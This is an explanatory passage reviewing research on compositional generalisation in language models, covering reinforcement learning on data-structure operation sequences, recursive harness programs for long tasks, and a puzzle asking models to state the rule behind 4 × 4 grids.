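Developers now often train language models further with reinforcement learning. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and training makes the kinds of solution that earn a reward more likely. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested whether it is enough to practise the individual steps. Their problems involve operations on data structures, such as lists and trees:

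```
single operation:
  [1, 2, 3], insert 4 at position 2   → [1, 2, 4, 3]

sequence:
  [1, 2, 3], insert 4 at position 2   → [1, 2, 4, 3]
             delete position 0        → [2, 4, 3]
             insert 5 at position 1   → [2, 5, 4, 3]
```

The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, only on single operations and another only on sequences. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct. Training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and test problems had lengths of up to 30.

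The copy trained on single operations usually got better at them but improved little on sequences, while the copy trained on sequences did well on both. The difference between them was larger on sequences that mixed insertions with deletions, where two other models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

The difference was largest for a tree that the model builds by splitting a list, working on each half and merging the results. Both copies could do the individual steps almost perfectly. But on the whole problem, the accuracy of the copy trained on single steps soon fell to nearly zero as the lists got longer. The other copy did much better, though its accuracy also fell sharply.

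Each sequence contains several operations, so the second copy had more practice at them in the same number of training steps. This doesn't explain the result, because both copies were about equally accurate on single operations. The difficulty lies in staying correct throughout a sequence, which He and colleagues express as a bound:

```
probability of a wrong final answer ≤ C · ε
```

Here ε is the error rate on the single operations used in training. C measures how well those operations cover the situations that arise during a sequence, and under the paper's assumptions it is at least as large as the number of steps. With good coverage, an error rate of 1 per cent and 20 steps, the bound is 20 per cent. If errors are independent and none can be undone, the actual figure is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18 per cent. If the sequence leads to situations that were rare in training, C is larger and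 the bound is looser. The bound gives no guarantee for situations that single-operation training never includes, such as having two halves of a list ready to process at once.

Reinforcement learning also generalised better to longer problems than supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, which did well only at familiar lengths. He and colleagues then tested two further kinds of novelty:

- **Structural shift.** They made search trees more lopsided or more balanced than in training, and graphs denser or sparser. The model trained on whole problems beat the original model on every variant, but its advantage was smaller on lopsided trees and sparse graphs.
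- **Unseen skills.** They used trees and graphs of points in two dimensions, and stories about clinic appointments or space travel that hide a familiar problem. Here the gains were small. For the two-dimensional problems, training directly on the new task helped much more.

"Structure" here means the shape of the data, not of a phrase, and the operations stay the same when that shape changes. The results suggest that training on whole problems helps a model recombine operations it has practised but does little to teach it new ones.

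In a pilot test on a more practical task, Qwen3-4B-Instruct had to turn requests into calls to software functions. Training on requests that needed one call did not carry over well to requests that needed several, but training on requests that needed several calls helped with both kinds.

This approach is closely related to data augmentation, since a program can generate any number of data-structure problems and check the answers. Developers still have to know which operations users will need, but the results are a reason to generate whole problems as well as their parts.

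### Putting the structure in a surrounding program

Another option is to keep the model's architecture unchanged and put the structure in a program around it, often called a harness. An early version was least-to-most prompting (2023), which has the model divide a problem into simpler ones and solve them in order. *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) studies a more general form, the Recursive Language Model.

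The harness stores a long document outside the model's input, and the model writes code to work on it. That code can cut the document into pieces, call a language model on each piece and combine the answers. For example, to count how many questions in a long list are about places, the code could send the model 50 questions at a time and add up the results. A list ten times as long needs more calls, but each call looks like the earlier ones. The program can repeat a step without the model having to learn a longer version of it, much as a grammar rule can apply to its own output.

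In their first experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on short tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. The model often learned the short tasks better without a harness, but those gains carried over poorly to the long ones. With the Recursive Language Model, performance on long tasks closely followed performance on short ones. A simpler harness that could run code but not call the model on pieces of text also worked well when code could solve the whole task, but did worse when the task required understanding many passages.

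The next tests used eight harder collections of long tasks, such as searching a large set of documents or comparing expert texts. The table gives average scores out of 100.

| Method | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Model without a harness | 22.6 | 30.5 |
| Recursive harness, no extra training | 15.3 | 46.1 |
| Harness and reinforcement learning on short tasks | 22.3 | 48.5 |
| Harness and reinforcement learning on synthetic tasks | 25.0 | 52.9 |
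| Harness and fine-tuning on synthetic solutions | not reported | 58.5 |

The harness alone greatly improved the stronger model but made the weaker one worse, so a model has to be good enough to use the structure. Fine-tuning on synthetic solutions added 12.4 points to the stronger model's score with the harness, a relative gain of 26.9 per cent. However, the synthetic tasks were not independent of the test, because another language model, Claude Opus 5.5, designed them after seeing separate examples of each benchmark. The objection to augmentation that imitates the test data applies here too. Training on short tasks that were not designed for these benchmarks added only 2.4 points.

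A final experiment chained four tasks, and the model had to solve each one to receive the next. The fine-tuned model completed 55.2 per cent of the chains when it worked in one continuous process. Telling it to pass the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of the harness lowered this to 47.2 per cent, but training it to do so raised it to 77.5 per cent. The model solved individual tasks 97.5 per cent of the time, so it would have completed about 90 per cent of the chains if successes were independent. Combining the tasks therefore lost some accuracy even with a suitable program.

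### Asking the model for the rule

Another way to avoid the exposure problem is to show the model every example and ask for the rule behind them. Xu and colleagues did this with a puzzle in which four letters determine a 4 × 4 grid of dots and stars. Each letter controls its own four cells and has two possible values, so there are 16 possible grids. The model sees all 16 and writes a Python program that reproduces them.

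The score measures how compactly the program describes the grids. A program that has found the rule needs only the eight letter values and the four cells that each one controls, which makes 8 × (1 + 4) = 40 symbols. A program that lists every example needs 16 × (4 + 16) = 320. Each wrong grid counts as 20 extra symbols:

```
score = 100 × (320 − symbols − 20 × errors) / 280     (limited to 0–100)

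rule found, no errors:       100
rule found, two errors:       86
all examples listed:           0
```

The table gives the average scores of five models from 2024 and 2025. The columns show which cells each letter controls.

| Model | One row | One 2 × 2 block | One column | Four random cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 95.7 | 57.1 | 27.3 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.9 | 43.0 | 30.4 | 10.0 |
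| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.8 | 7.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.7 | 47.6 | 14.7 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The examples contain enough information to find the rule in every column. Comparing two grids whose inputs differ in only one letter shows what that letter controls. The models mostly did well only when the cells a letter controlled were next to each other in the text. Even when each letter controlled a whole row, DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 89.8 to 26.5 once the order of the letters no longer matched the order of the rows.

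A low score doesn't prove that a model could not find the rule, because a program that lists all 16 examples also reproduces them correctly. Weak programming is a less likely explanation for a low score, because when Xu and colleagues explained the random-cell rule in English, the four models they checked wrote a correct program in 98 to 100 per cent of cases.

Xu and colleagues also ran an ordinary test of new combinations, in which they gave DeepSeek-V3.2, in its reasoning mode, eight examples and asked for the grid of an unseen input. It was right every time when letters controlled rows and 87 per cent of the time when they controlled blocks, but its rule scores were only 65 for rows and 2 for blocks. Across the models, accuracy on new grids and rule scores were not significantly correlated. A model can therefore answer correctly without stating a compact rule, and researchers don't yet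 know how the processes that produce the two kinds of answer are related.
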